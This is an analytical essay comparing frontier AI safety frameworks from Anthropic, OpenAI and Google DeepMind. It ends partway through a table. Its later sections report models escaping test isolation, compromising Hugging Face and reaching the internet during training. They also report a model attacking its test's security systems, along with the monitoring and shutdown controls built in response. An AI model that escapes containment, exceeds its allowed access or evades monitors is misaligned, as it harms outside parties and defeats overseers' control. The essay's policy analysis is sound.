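Under a scaling policy, a company whose newest model falls well short of every capability threshold may train a bigger one without giving a reason. Soares's rule would have the company wait until one of its published reasons for doing so applies. Mowshowitz suggested that such reasons might be that a rival has pulled well ahead, that the company needs a stronger model for its research on controlling AI, or that someone has proved the new model would be safe.

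The first of those reasons could make the rule ineffective, because in a close race nearly every company can cite a rival that is ahead or soon might be, and all of them would keep scaling. The reversed default therefore needs somebody to restrain the whole field. Soares wanted governments to do this by capping the computing power that companies may use, monitoring chips, halting the development of better ones, and appointing independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company imposes on everyone else. He also pointed to a problem that a single company's policy can't solve, which is what happens if the tests trigger and the leading companies stop, but smaller groups catch up a little later.

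Karnofsky's defence of RSPs started from similar beliefs. If it were up to Karnofsky, the world would immediately pause work on larger language models, the hardware for training them and the algorithms that could substitute for either. The pause might last decades, perhaps with small steps forward in between. But it was not up to Karnofsky, and the value of a partial pause was less clear, so RSPs seemed "a robustly good compromise" with people who saw things differently. Simeon Campos answered that the strong pushback showed the compromise wasn't robust.

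Greenblatt's view falls between these. He guessed that good RSPs might reduce the risk about fivefold, where Christiano had suggested tenfold. He also warned that some stricter-sounding demands amount to a ban. One example is requiring a *safety case* (a structured argument from evidence that a model is safe) based on an understanding of the model's inner workings. Greenblatt thought this kind of argument was quite unlikely to be available within five years. That is a serious problem for someone trying to design a rule that companies would accept, but it would not be an objection for Soares, who wanted an indefinite pause.

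Anthropic later made a small move toward the critics' position. Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy shifted the burden of proof about danger, but it did not require the company to explain why it needed a more capable model.

### The missing risk estimate

Campos had spent months working on AI standards with European and international bodies, and compared RSPs with how other hazardous industries operate. A nuclear regulator or an aircraft maker typically first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then looks systematically for ways things could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each one is, and adds protections until the total risk falls below the limit. After that, it continues to monitor the risk and reports to the people who bear it.

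Campos argued that RSPs skip the beginning of this process and start with capabilities, which are only symptoms of a risk. For example, a policy might be triggered when most people with a life sciences degree could build a bioweapon with a model's help. Without a stated limit on risk, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity, Campos saw no way to tell whether it would be acceptable if only 10% of them could.

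Campos drew a comparison with nuclear power. The US regulator requires reactor designs to keep the estimated frequency of core damage to at most once in 10,000 years. Outsiders can calculate that a hundred reactors that only just met this limit would together have about a 1% chance of a damaged core each year, and can object if they think that is too high. Version 1.0, in contrast, described some dangers as "unlikely". Mowshowitz agreed with Campos and complained that readers couldn't tell whether the word meant 99% safe, 99.9% safe or something else.

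Campos's second complaint was that RSPs can miss dangers nobody has listed. Nuclear accidents have tended to surprise engineers, and an RSP that tests for a few known threats has no procedure for finding others, including harm from several abilities combined.

An obvious objection is that nobody understands large AI models nearly as well as engineers understand reactors, so any probability would be a guess. Campos replied that nuclear engineers were in a similar position in the 1970s and got better at estimating by doing it. When Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, the answers ranged up to 5%. These answers show why better estimates are needed, but also how hard they are to make, since the respondents were people around Campos and were judging ASL-3 systems before any such system existed. Anthropic has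 sold models under ASL-3 protections since May 2025 without causing human extinction, but so short a record can't distinguish a risk of 5% a year from a risk of nearly zero. To improve on the survey, Campos proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters and risk experts with no ties to the companies.

Hubinger found this criticism frustrating because nearly all of it concerned whether the existing RSPs were sufficient, and he already agreed that they weren't. That is a fair defence of RSPs as a starting point, but it doesn't address Campos's claim that the design itself was wrong and that companies should have begun with the risk standards other industries already use.

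The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, written in early 2024 for the US standards agency NIST, makes a more moderate version of the same demand. The Federation regarded the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI as a net benefit, but noted that neither company had publicly stated how much risk it would accept, and asked both to do so in numbers. It admitted that no scientifically grounded method existed for measuring the chance of an AI catastrophe. It also warned that premature precision could lead a company to tick outdated boxes instead of using its judgement. This account of the trade-off seems about right to me, except that a rough number with its reasoning attached is still easier to challenge than "unlikely".

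Campos's third complaint was about the exception for competitors, which he called the "white knight clause". He argued that a company may decide the world is safer with itself in the lead, and that no company thinks of itself as the bad guy. Wasil also objected that companies could break their commitments if they feared losing to a less careful rival, though he granted that Anthropic was honest to admit this. Both objections fit ARC Evals' general proposal better than version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, which had a narrow emergency exception, and Campos acknowledged that Anthropic's clause was weaker. Version 2.0, a year later, had a wider exception that came closer to what the two critics had warned about.

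The proposals differ most clearly in an ordinary case. Suppose a company has a well-guarded model that falls a little short of every threshold, and wants to train one with three times the effective compute:

| Rule | What the company must do first |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version 1.0 | Nothing more, though it must test again by the time effective compute has grown fourfold |
| Conditional pause commitment | Check its published conditions for stopping, and carry on if none applies |
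| Soares's reversed default | Show that one of its published reasons for needing a stronger model applies |
| Campos's risk management | Estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and carry on only if the result is below a published limit |

### Names that changed less

OpenAI avoided the term "responsible scaling" from the start. In its answer to the British government, it promised a *risk-informed development policy*, explaining that capabilities can rise dramatically without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. This is correct as an objection to the word "scaling", but it has less force against the policies themselves, since ARC Evals and Anthropic already took such improvements into account. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's answer contained no numbers or triggers and so committed the company to nothing.

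By December 2023 OpenAI had chosen another name, the Preparedness Framework, and published a first version with thresholds. Mowshowitz, who had found "responsible scaling policy" inaccurate, welcomed the new name in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The Federation of American Scientists went further and used "preparedness framework" for every company's policy, including Anthropic's. It argued that "responsible scaling" presupposes more scaling, whereas "preparedness" conveys that developers must get ready for catastrophic risks. But it also found OpenAI's document structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline of an RSP, so the new name did not mark a new kind of policy. "Preparedness" also has a weakness as a general term, because a company can be prepared for something without agreeing to stop.

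Campos preferred "voluntary safety commitments", and wanted every such document to open by admitting that it was voluntary. This would not change the rules, but it could change what lawmakers concluded from them. The suggestion came up again in May 2024, when sixteen companies made promises at a summit in Seoul. According to *new voluntary commitments ai seoul summit*, a forum post that reproduces the text, they agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks", to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and in extreme cases "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The neutral title avoided the dispute over "responsible". The text also partly allowed for Campos's approach, since companies could base their thresholds on estimates of risk, but they could also use capabilities alone.

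In the discussion below that post, one participant argued for "voluntary safety commitments" as the general term, because the public and governments should decide whether scaling is responsible, and because "RSP" was already the name of Anthropic's own document. Another replied that the phrase covered too much. Hjalmar Wijk, who had worked at ARC Evals and whose comment also appears in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, then listed what sets an RSP apart:

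- **Scaling commitments:** the promises cover creating and containing a model as well as deploying it.
- **Red lines:** the developer states in advance where even creating a model would be unsafe with its current methods, including points where it doesn't know how to ensure safety.
- **Iterative updates:** where it doesn't yet know what protections would be enough, it stops at an earlier point until it has published a new policy and the public has had a chance to examine it.
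- **Evaluations and accountability:** it gives outsiders evidence that it won't suddenly cross a red line, and that it will carry out its promises faithfully.

Wijk gave examples of promises that are not RSPs. A promise to filter misuse and share incident reports doesn't qualify because it concerns only deployment. A promise to have superb security and spend enormous sums on safety research by 2026 doesn't qualify either. Wijk thought that would be wonderful, but it doesn't identify when those protections would stop being enough, or what the company would do if a dangerous model arrived in 2025.

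Wijk also said that most RSPs concentrate on scaling and containment and tend to be vague about deployment. Mowshowitz had found almost the opposite in Anthropic's policy. They disagree mostly because they count security requirements differently. Wijk treats "secure the weights before you continue" as a commitment about scaling, while Mowshowitz discounts it because the company can satisfy it and continue.

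A participant who liked Wijk's list pointed out that no existing policy met it. Anthropic came closest, with its promise to define ASL-4 first, but it had not promised the public time to examine the definition. In every policy, company leaders would decide when protections were sufficient. No RSPs existed in May 2024 if the term requires all four features. Otherwise, the participant argued, the term means little more than a voluntary commitment related to scaling.

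The participant who had found "voluntary safety commitments" too broad accepted that "responsible" was a poor word and offered "iterated" or "tiered scaling policy" instead. The participant argued that this fairly specific kind of policy needs its own name, so that even people who doubt its value can distinguish it from later policies they might support. This convinced the advocate of the broader term. Also, if there were only a general term, a company could drop its promise to pause and still truthfully say that it has a safety framework.

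## How do policies that centre on release decisions work?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind apply most of their safety rules when they release a model. Each also has a few clauses that apply to training. Whether either company has promised to stop training depends on the exact wording of those clauses.

### OpenAI's beta version

OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework as a beta on 18 December 2023. It rated risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. Testers would score each model twice in each category, once without safeguards, including copies fine-tuned for misuse, and once with safeguards in place.

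The first score determined how well OpenAI had to guard the model, and the second determined whether OpenAI could deploy it or keep developing it. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below, and only those that scored high or below "can be developed further". The limit on development could require OpenAI to stop training, but OpenAI softened it by exempting work that made the model safer and by describing a pause in deployment or development as "the last resort (but potentially necessary)". OpenAI also promised to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled, compared with Anthropic's fourfold interval.

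OpenAI later called the second score a "flawed approach", because it came from running the same capability tests again on the protected model. A model trained to refuse will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge. That result shows that the model refuses the tester, but it is weak evidence that the model would resist someone who spends a month looking for a jailbreak.

### High and Critical in version 2

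Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI now tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. The model must have a plausible route to causing the harm, and the relevant ability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must either happen at once or be impossible to remedy.

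Three categories met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not, and now handles it through usage rules. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", partly because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting.

Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly worse, and a model that reaches Critical opens an unprecedented route to such harm.

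| Category | High | Safeguards listed at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external deployment | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of significant vulnerabilities | Security controls; misuse safeguards for external deployment; safeguards against the model itself for large-scale internal deployment | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
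| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a good mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher, measured against 2024 | Security controls | Is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

At the High capability level, OpenAI requires security controls during development but requires misuse safeguards only before release. It can therefore train a model that would help a novice make a biological weapon and keep that model on its own servers before the misuse filters work. Only the table's cybersecurity row specifically covers large-scale use by staff. For self-improvement, where nearly all the danger comes from internal use, the table lists only security controls.

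### Who recommends and who decides

Before each deployment that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can order a closer look, such as a laboratory study or having human experts try to misuse the model.

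If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk that remains. To address malicious use, they can argue that nobody can get the dangerous help, that monitors would catch an abuser in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. This method is better than rerunning the capability test because it requires evidence about the safeguards.

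The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. It may also decide without the group, which OpenAI notes cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. The people who know most about the risk therefore have no veto, and the board, which alone can overrule the chief executive, may hear about the matter late.

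### Must OpenAI ever stop training?

For each of the three categories, OpenAI's policy requires it to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's automatic halt ends once the company has specified the safeguards standard, even if the safeguards aren't yet installed. A separate rule still requires enough safeguards to minimise the risk during development, whatever the release plans, so OpenAI couldn't just write a standard and carry on. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and if the update contained the standard, the halt would never begin. Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 had the same structure, and worked mainly as a deadline for writing a definition.

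The clause also does not specify what has to stop. The beta required mitigations "for that model", whereas "further development" in version 2 could mean one model or every model of similar ability. If it means one model, a company could halt one training run and start another without slowing down much.

OpenAI changed the Critical thresholds too, and not all in one direction:

- **Biology:** under the beta, a model was Critical if it enabled anyone at all to create a known weapon. Version 2 dropped that condition.
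- **Cybersecurity:** the beta's threshold required unknown flaws "across all software projects". Version 2 requires them only in many hardened critical systems, which a model would reach sooner.
- **Autonomy:** the beta counted a model as Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild. Version 2 moved this to the research categories, which have no rule for halting.

The change in testing may matter more than any of these. Version 2 has no testing schedule based on effective compute. It requires tests before a covered deployment, which includes major agents that only staff use, and OpenAI will test a model in mid-training if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. A duty to halt development is less effective when the company normally checks for the trigger at the end of development. All this was theoretical until the threshold became relevant in 2026.

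### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

In a response to the British government, Google DeepMind (2023) outlined an approach with steps before, during and after training. The company published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) described the framework as broadly following responsible capability scaling, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. A commenter under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a forum copy of the same summary, criticised the company for promising only to "formulate a response plan" when a model triggered its tests. The commenter called this "a baseline of zero" because any action would satisfy it.

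The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, confirmed that it was still the newest edition in late September. Google DeepMind identifies foreseeable routes to severe harm and, for each one, sets a *critical capability level* at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. The five critical levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, faster AI research, and fully automated AI research. Two lower *tracked capability levels* cover harm that is significant but not severe. An alert threshold just under each critical level is meant to give warning before the next full assessment.

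Google DeepMind separates two kinds of protection. *Security mitigations* stop people from stealing or tampering with a model's weights. *Deployment mitigations*, such as refusal training, monitoring and identity checks, stop people from misusing a running model, or stop the model itself from doing harm.

Its security recommendations use a scale from RAND, an American research institute, in which higher levels are meant to stop stronger attackers. It recommends "level 2+" for models that reach its weapons, cyber or manipulation thresholds, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or terrorists. It recommends level 3 for models that accelerate AI research and level 4 for those that automate it, but stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4 together.

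A model reaches the acceleration level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. By then the acceleration has already happened, so advance warning depends on the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the research process, although some parts were becoming automated with people still involved.

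### What Google DeepMind requires inside the company

The two kinds of protection apply at different stages:

| Critical level the model has reached | Adequate security needed for | Deployment mitigations needed for |
|---|---|---|
| None | No extra requirement | No extra requirement |
| Weapons, cyber or manipulation | Further development and any deployment | External deployment |
| Accelerating or automating AI research | Further development and any deployment | External deployment and high-risk internal deployment |

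Google DeepMind treats deployment mitigations against misuse as "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Its reason is that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its own staff. That is plausible for weapons, since employees are few and known compared with the public. It doesn't help with a model that acts on its own, because a background check on an engineer doesn't show how the model will behave.

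The rule is stricter for models at the research levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that large-scale internal use of these models can also pose risk, so Google DeepMind would now review a safety case before such use as well as before an external launch. Version 3.0 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covered "large scale internal deployment".

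Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", meaning employee uses that could enable a severe threat, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research. This is probably a better criterion, because one agent that controls security infrastructure could do more damage than ten thousand employees using a chatbot to write emails. But an auditor could measure scale, whereas someone at Google has to judge whether a use is high-risk.

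Version 3.1 extends the same rule to a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in a newsletter by staff of the research centre GovAI, called this definition "notably vague" and arguably the most important one to get right. The reviewer welcomed the new levels and the stronger security, but objected that the governance section does not identify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. OpenAI's arrangement gives the chief executive a lot of power, but outsiders know who is responsible.

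### Must Google DeepMind ever stop training?

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework does not explicitly require the company to halt development. However, it treats a model at a critical level as acceptable "for further development or deployment" only if its security is good enough, which implies that the company should not develop such a model further while its security is inadequate. In 2025, when version 3.0 had a similar condition, METR counted Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development.

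However, the condition is easy to satisfy. Google DeepMind can reach the recommended security level or "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", for instance because it matches what other companies do for similar models. It can also conclude that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. A company that found its security below the recommended level could respond in several permitted ways before it had to consider stopping. OpenAI's Critical clause is narrower but much clearer, because "halt" has an ordinary meaning that employees and journalists can hold the company to.

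### When the company publishes the weights

Both companies mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and this changes what a release decision involves. The safeguards that OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on mostly stop working:

| Safeguard | Model on the company's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
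| Refusal training | Works until someone finds a jailbreak, which the company can patch | A skilled user can train the refusals away |
| Filters and monitoring | The company applies them to every request | They run only if the user chooses to run them |
| Identity checks and bans | The company can cut off an abuser | There is no account to close |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Leaves less for a jailbreak to extract | Still helps, though someone can train the model on the missing material |
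| Withdrawal | The company can switch the model off | Copies remain |

Once a model's weights are public, removing dangerous training data is the only safeguard that keeps much of its value, because stripping out a model's refusals cannot restore knowledge it never had. Release is therefore the last point at which Meta controls a model, so its framework rules out releasing one at its "high" level, whereas OpenAI could add filters to a "High" model and sell access to it.

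Publishing a model's weights also makes testing mistakes permanent. A company that hosts its model and finds a new danger six months later can add a filter the same day, but it can't add one to copies that other people run. Those people also keep improving the model. At Anthropic's informal estimate of about 3x in effective compute per year, the improvements would come to about 9x after two years, so a test on release day needs a much larger safety margin than a test of a hosted model.

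OpenAI's policy accounts for some of this. Its testers should include fine-tuning if the company plans to publish the weights, and publishing the weights of an existing model counts as a new deployment that may need new reports. Google DeepMind's approach is looser because a judgement in favour of open release can replace the security requirement. Some exception is necessary, since there is no point in protecting weights from theft when anyone can download them. But the decision then depends entirely on weighing benefits against risks, and Google DeepMind gives no method for doing so.

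### The case for gating release

The simplest argument for focusing on release decisions is that most people first get access to a model when it is released. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen can't use a model that is available only to a few thousand vetted employees. For this kind of misuse, a good release decision prevents most of the harm that stopping training would prevent, provided nobody steals the weights.

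Delaying a release costs a company much less than pausing training, so the company is more likely to keep a promise to do it. A pause in training leaves expensive chips and researchers idle, whereas a delayed release loses some sales but lets work on the next model continue. The company can also release a model in stages, which is hard to do with a training run.

On 30 September 2026, for example, Google withheld its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in *谷歌发布Gemini 4模型 强调安全防“越狱”* (2026) that only trusted cybersecurity defenders could use it until Google had improved its safeguards. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Defenders got a head start, and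 the delay was short enough for a company with close competitors to accept. I would be cautious about concluding more, because the delay would probably also have been short if the remaining problems were small.

Another advantage of deciding at release is that testers can examine the finished model. A rule that stops training has to rely on forecasts of what the next model will be able to do, and people disagree about those forecasts.

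### What a release gate misses

Theft is the most obvious gap in policies that centre on release decisions. The UK Government's 2023 guidance warned that merely developing a high-risk system may lead to harm through a leak, theft or internal deployment. Once a model is stolen, its developer has no more control over it than if the weights had been published, although only the thief has access. Both companies therefore have separate security rules that apply before release, and much of the protection depends on those rules.

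Policies that centre on release decisions are limited because the deployment mitigations a developer reviews do not apply once a model is stolen. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but recommends only security level 2+ for it. It argues that society can adapt and automate its defences, so stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

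Internal use is harder to cover with a release rule, because a model that only staff use never comes up for release. Both frameworks have begun to cover internal use, but only for some dangers and some uses. A release review also does nothing to prevent harm during training, and a deceptively aligned model may pass it.

The timing of a release review also creates an incentive to approve the model. By then, the company has paid for the model, promised it to customers and perhaps seen a rival launch first, so the people judging whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk have a strong motive to decide that they do. A pause in training puts the company under similar pressure, but before it has spent all the money.

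Some of these gaps come from how companies schedule their tests, and would be fairly easy to fix. Google DeepMind tests various checkpoints for large changes in ability and may run its full assessment at any time, but its only fixed deadline for that assessment is before a new model's first external deployment. If it kept its best model in-house for a year, it would have no fixed deadline to fully assess that model during the year, even if it used the model throughout to help build the next one.

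## Why did the rules move back into training and internal use?

A company could plausibly keep its best model in-house for a year, as Stix and colleagues at the research group Apollo Research foresaw in 2025. A release rule can come too late even for a model that does reach customers.

Suppose a company finishes a model in January and plans to release it in July. In the meantime, its engineers use the model to write code, run experiments and prepare its successor. Even an excellent review in July would come after the model has had six months of access to the company's systems. If the reviewers decide that they can't trust the model, the company also has to recheck six months of its work, including its work on the successor.

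Vetting the engineers helps against deliberate misuse, but not against a model that misbehaves by itself. In 2025 outsiders had little evidence about how internal models behaved, but OpenAI provided some in 2026.

In July of that year, OpenAI described an unreleased model that had pursued "misaligned actions" while staff were using it. Before redeploying the model, the company replayed a few of those sessions with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. In one of them, for no good reason, the model connected to other machines its user was running and tried unsuccessfully to connect to colleagues' machines. A review before public release could not have prevented any of this, because the model was already in use inside the company.

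### The Hugging Face incident

A more serious case that summer involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI described it in general terms in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

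OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure everything the models could do. That is sensible, but the tests used to decide whether to release a model can then be more dangerous than releasing it, because customers get the model with its safeguards on.

OpenAI later concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards it was using for customers at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the company already had adequate protections but was applying them at the wrong stage.

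OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it had concentrated on staff use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what that model could do.

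The Preparedness Framework didn't fill the gap either. OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical, and the High level's rule for large-scale internal deployment did not obviously cover a test of hacking ability.

In response, OpenAI paused all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the paused work item by item to decide what could resume. On 26 August it published a technical report alongside a separate investigation by METR, and introduced both in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company also began a wider review of what its models had been doing. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report that KSL published as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training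 with enhanced security, no internet access*. Hugging Face was therefore not the only outside organisation affected, though the number alone doesn't indicate how serious the other cases were.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

While dealing with this incident, OpenAI was also testing Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in it. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

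Under version 2, a halt at the Critical level lasts only until OpenAI has specified the protections. The company announced stricter controls in the same post that described its doubts about Astra, and it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet them. Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), described the slowdown as required by the framework.

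On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run, and many other Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing document and connects safeguards across training and deployment.

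Some new rules applied at once. OpenAI now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous top model. For Astra it required monitoring whenever the model used tools at all. The monitoring works in stages:

1. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token, meaning every word or piece of a word it produces.
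2. If they find something worrying, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
3. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. Those teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

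The last step is sensible because uncertainty leads to a pause. The rule about which models to monitor is less reassuring because it depends on someone correctly judging whether a new model is as capable as Sol. OpenAI left the model in the Hugging Face incident unmonitored because it had got a similar judgement wrong.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's output takes roughly 20% as much compute as producing it (inference), though this varies a lot between workloads. If a project uses half its compute to run the model and half to update the weights, monitoring all of the output adds about 10% to the total. Constantin therefore overstates the amount by describing it as a fifth of the machine. It is still a lot of money for a frontier company, and OpenAI also mentions "great cost and delays" from the security work.

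OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, after gathering more evidence, it formally designated Astra as its first Critical model. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. Working with expert testers, Astra turned unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working attacks.

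OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026), two days after the designation and just under four weeks after first raising the possibility. It limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Because about one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, OpenAI also relied on separate filters and on cutting off abusers.

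The company had also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks, along with a tempting opportunity to attack the security systems around the test instead of solving the task. Sol tried the attack in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. This was a large improvement on a failure OpenAI already knew about, but it was weaker evidence about failures the company hadn't seen.

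### The September pause

On 20 September a research model in training reached the live internet, which OpenAI had meant to make impossible. The company stopped that run. It then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and done more red-teaming, in which people or models attack the system to find weaknesses. The news agency IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) that OpenAI would not resume training the research model.

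It made that decision even though the training process had correctly penalised the model for what it did. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and only then gets a reward or penalty, so it may have to misbehave before it can learn not to. This does no harm in a sealed environment, but if the environment has a hole in it, the model may cause harm before it is penalised. OpenAI made a related point in October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, noting that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

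The monitoring worked better than it had that summer, but the response was slow. Forkast reported in *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Under the rule OpenAI had announced a month earlier, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes unless they could show the alarm was false, so the pause came about two hours late.

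OpenAI has since built *Control Room*, a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. It can halt the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if Control Room itself goes down, which addresses the kind of failure that happened in September.

The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the job, and the time before that matters more. In September the breach lasted about 165 minutes. It would have lasted about 46 minutes if detection had taken the same 15 minutes, staff had taken 30 minutes to decide, and the output had stopped 35 seconds later. If the alert had stopped the job automatically, the breach would have lasted about 16 minutes. OpenAI seems to have drawn the same conclusion, at least for this danger. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that training jobs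 now stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI's own models had also found weaknesses when the company had them attack its containment. Red-teaming is meant to find such holes, but it is hard to know how many remain, and a single one is enough for a model in training to get past the containment.

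### Safety cases for training

OpenAI explained the September pause by pointing to its safety case, the structured argument that the training run was safe. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. In fact the model could reach the internet, and although the monitors detected the breach, the step that should have then stopped the model failed.

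A safety case triggers a pause differently from a capability threshold. The company should stop whenever a claim the safety case depends on turns out to be wrong, even if the model is no more capable than the last one. This approach would have suited the Hugging Face incident better than a Critical threshold did, provided somebody had written down the assumption that the tests were isolated.

Writing the argument down also makes it easier to see how much depends on each protection. Suppose a network barrier fails in 1 in 100 runs, and monitoring and shutdown fail in 1 in 10 of those breaches. If the two failures are unrelated, a model gets out and stays out in 1 in 1,000 runs. But a model clever enough to get past the barrier may also be better at avoiding the monitors, so the true figure could be close to 1 in 100. A reviewer who knows only that there are two layers of defence can't tell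 which figure is closer to the truth.

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI now believed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. In May, OpenAI had committed only to risk assessments that "may" take place during development.

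OpenAI distinguishes this documentation from a full safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". Aviation and nuclear power have more rigorous safety cases, and OpenAI doubts it can match them soon because AI models develop new and complicated behaviour at each level of capability. Greenblatt warned in 2023 that a strict requirement of this kind could amount to a ban. OpenAI avoids such a ban by accepting a weaker argument that rests largely on containment and monitoring.

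That is a reasonable compromise while the barriers are stronger than the model. It becomes less reasonable as models get better at hacking, because the same ability that makes Astra dangerous also helps it find holes in barriers. OpenAI partly accepts this, writing in *Path to Astra* that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as capabilities increase. It expects its models to do most of the security work soon, including defending against other models. The safety case for a training run would then depend partly on how far the company can trust the models guarding it.

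### Three stages, with a review between them

OpenAI brought these practices together on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Where the model runs | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
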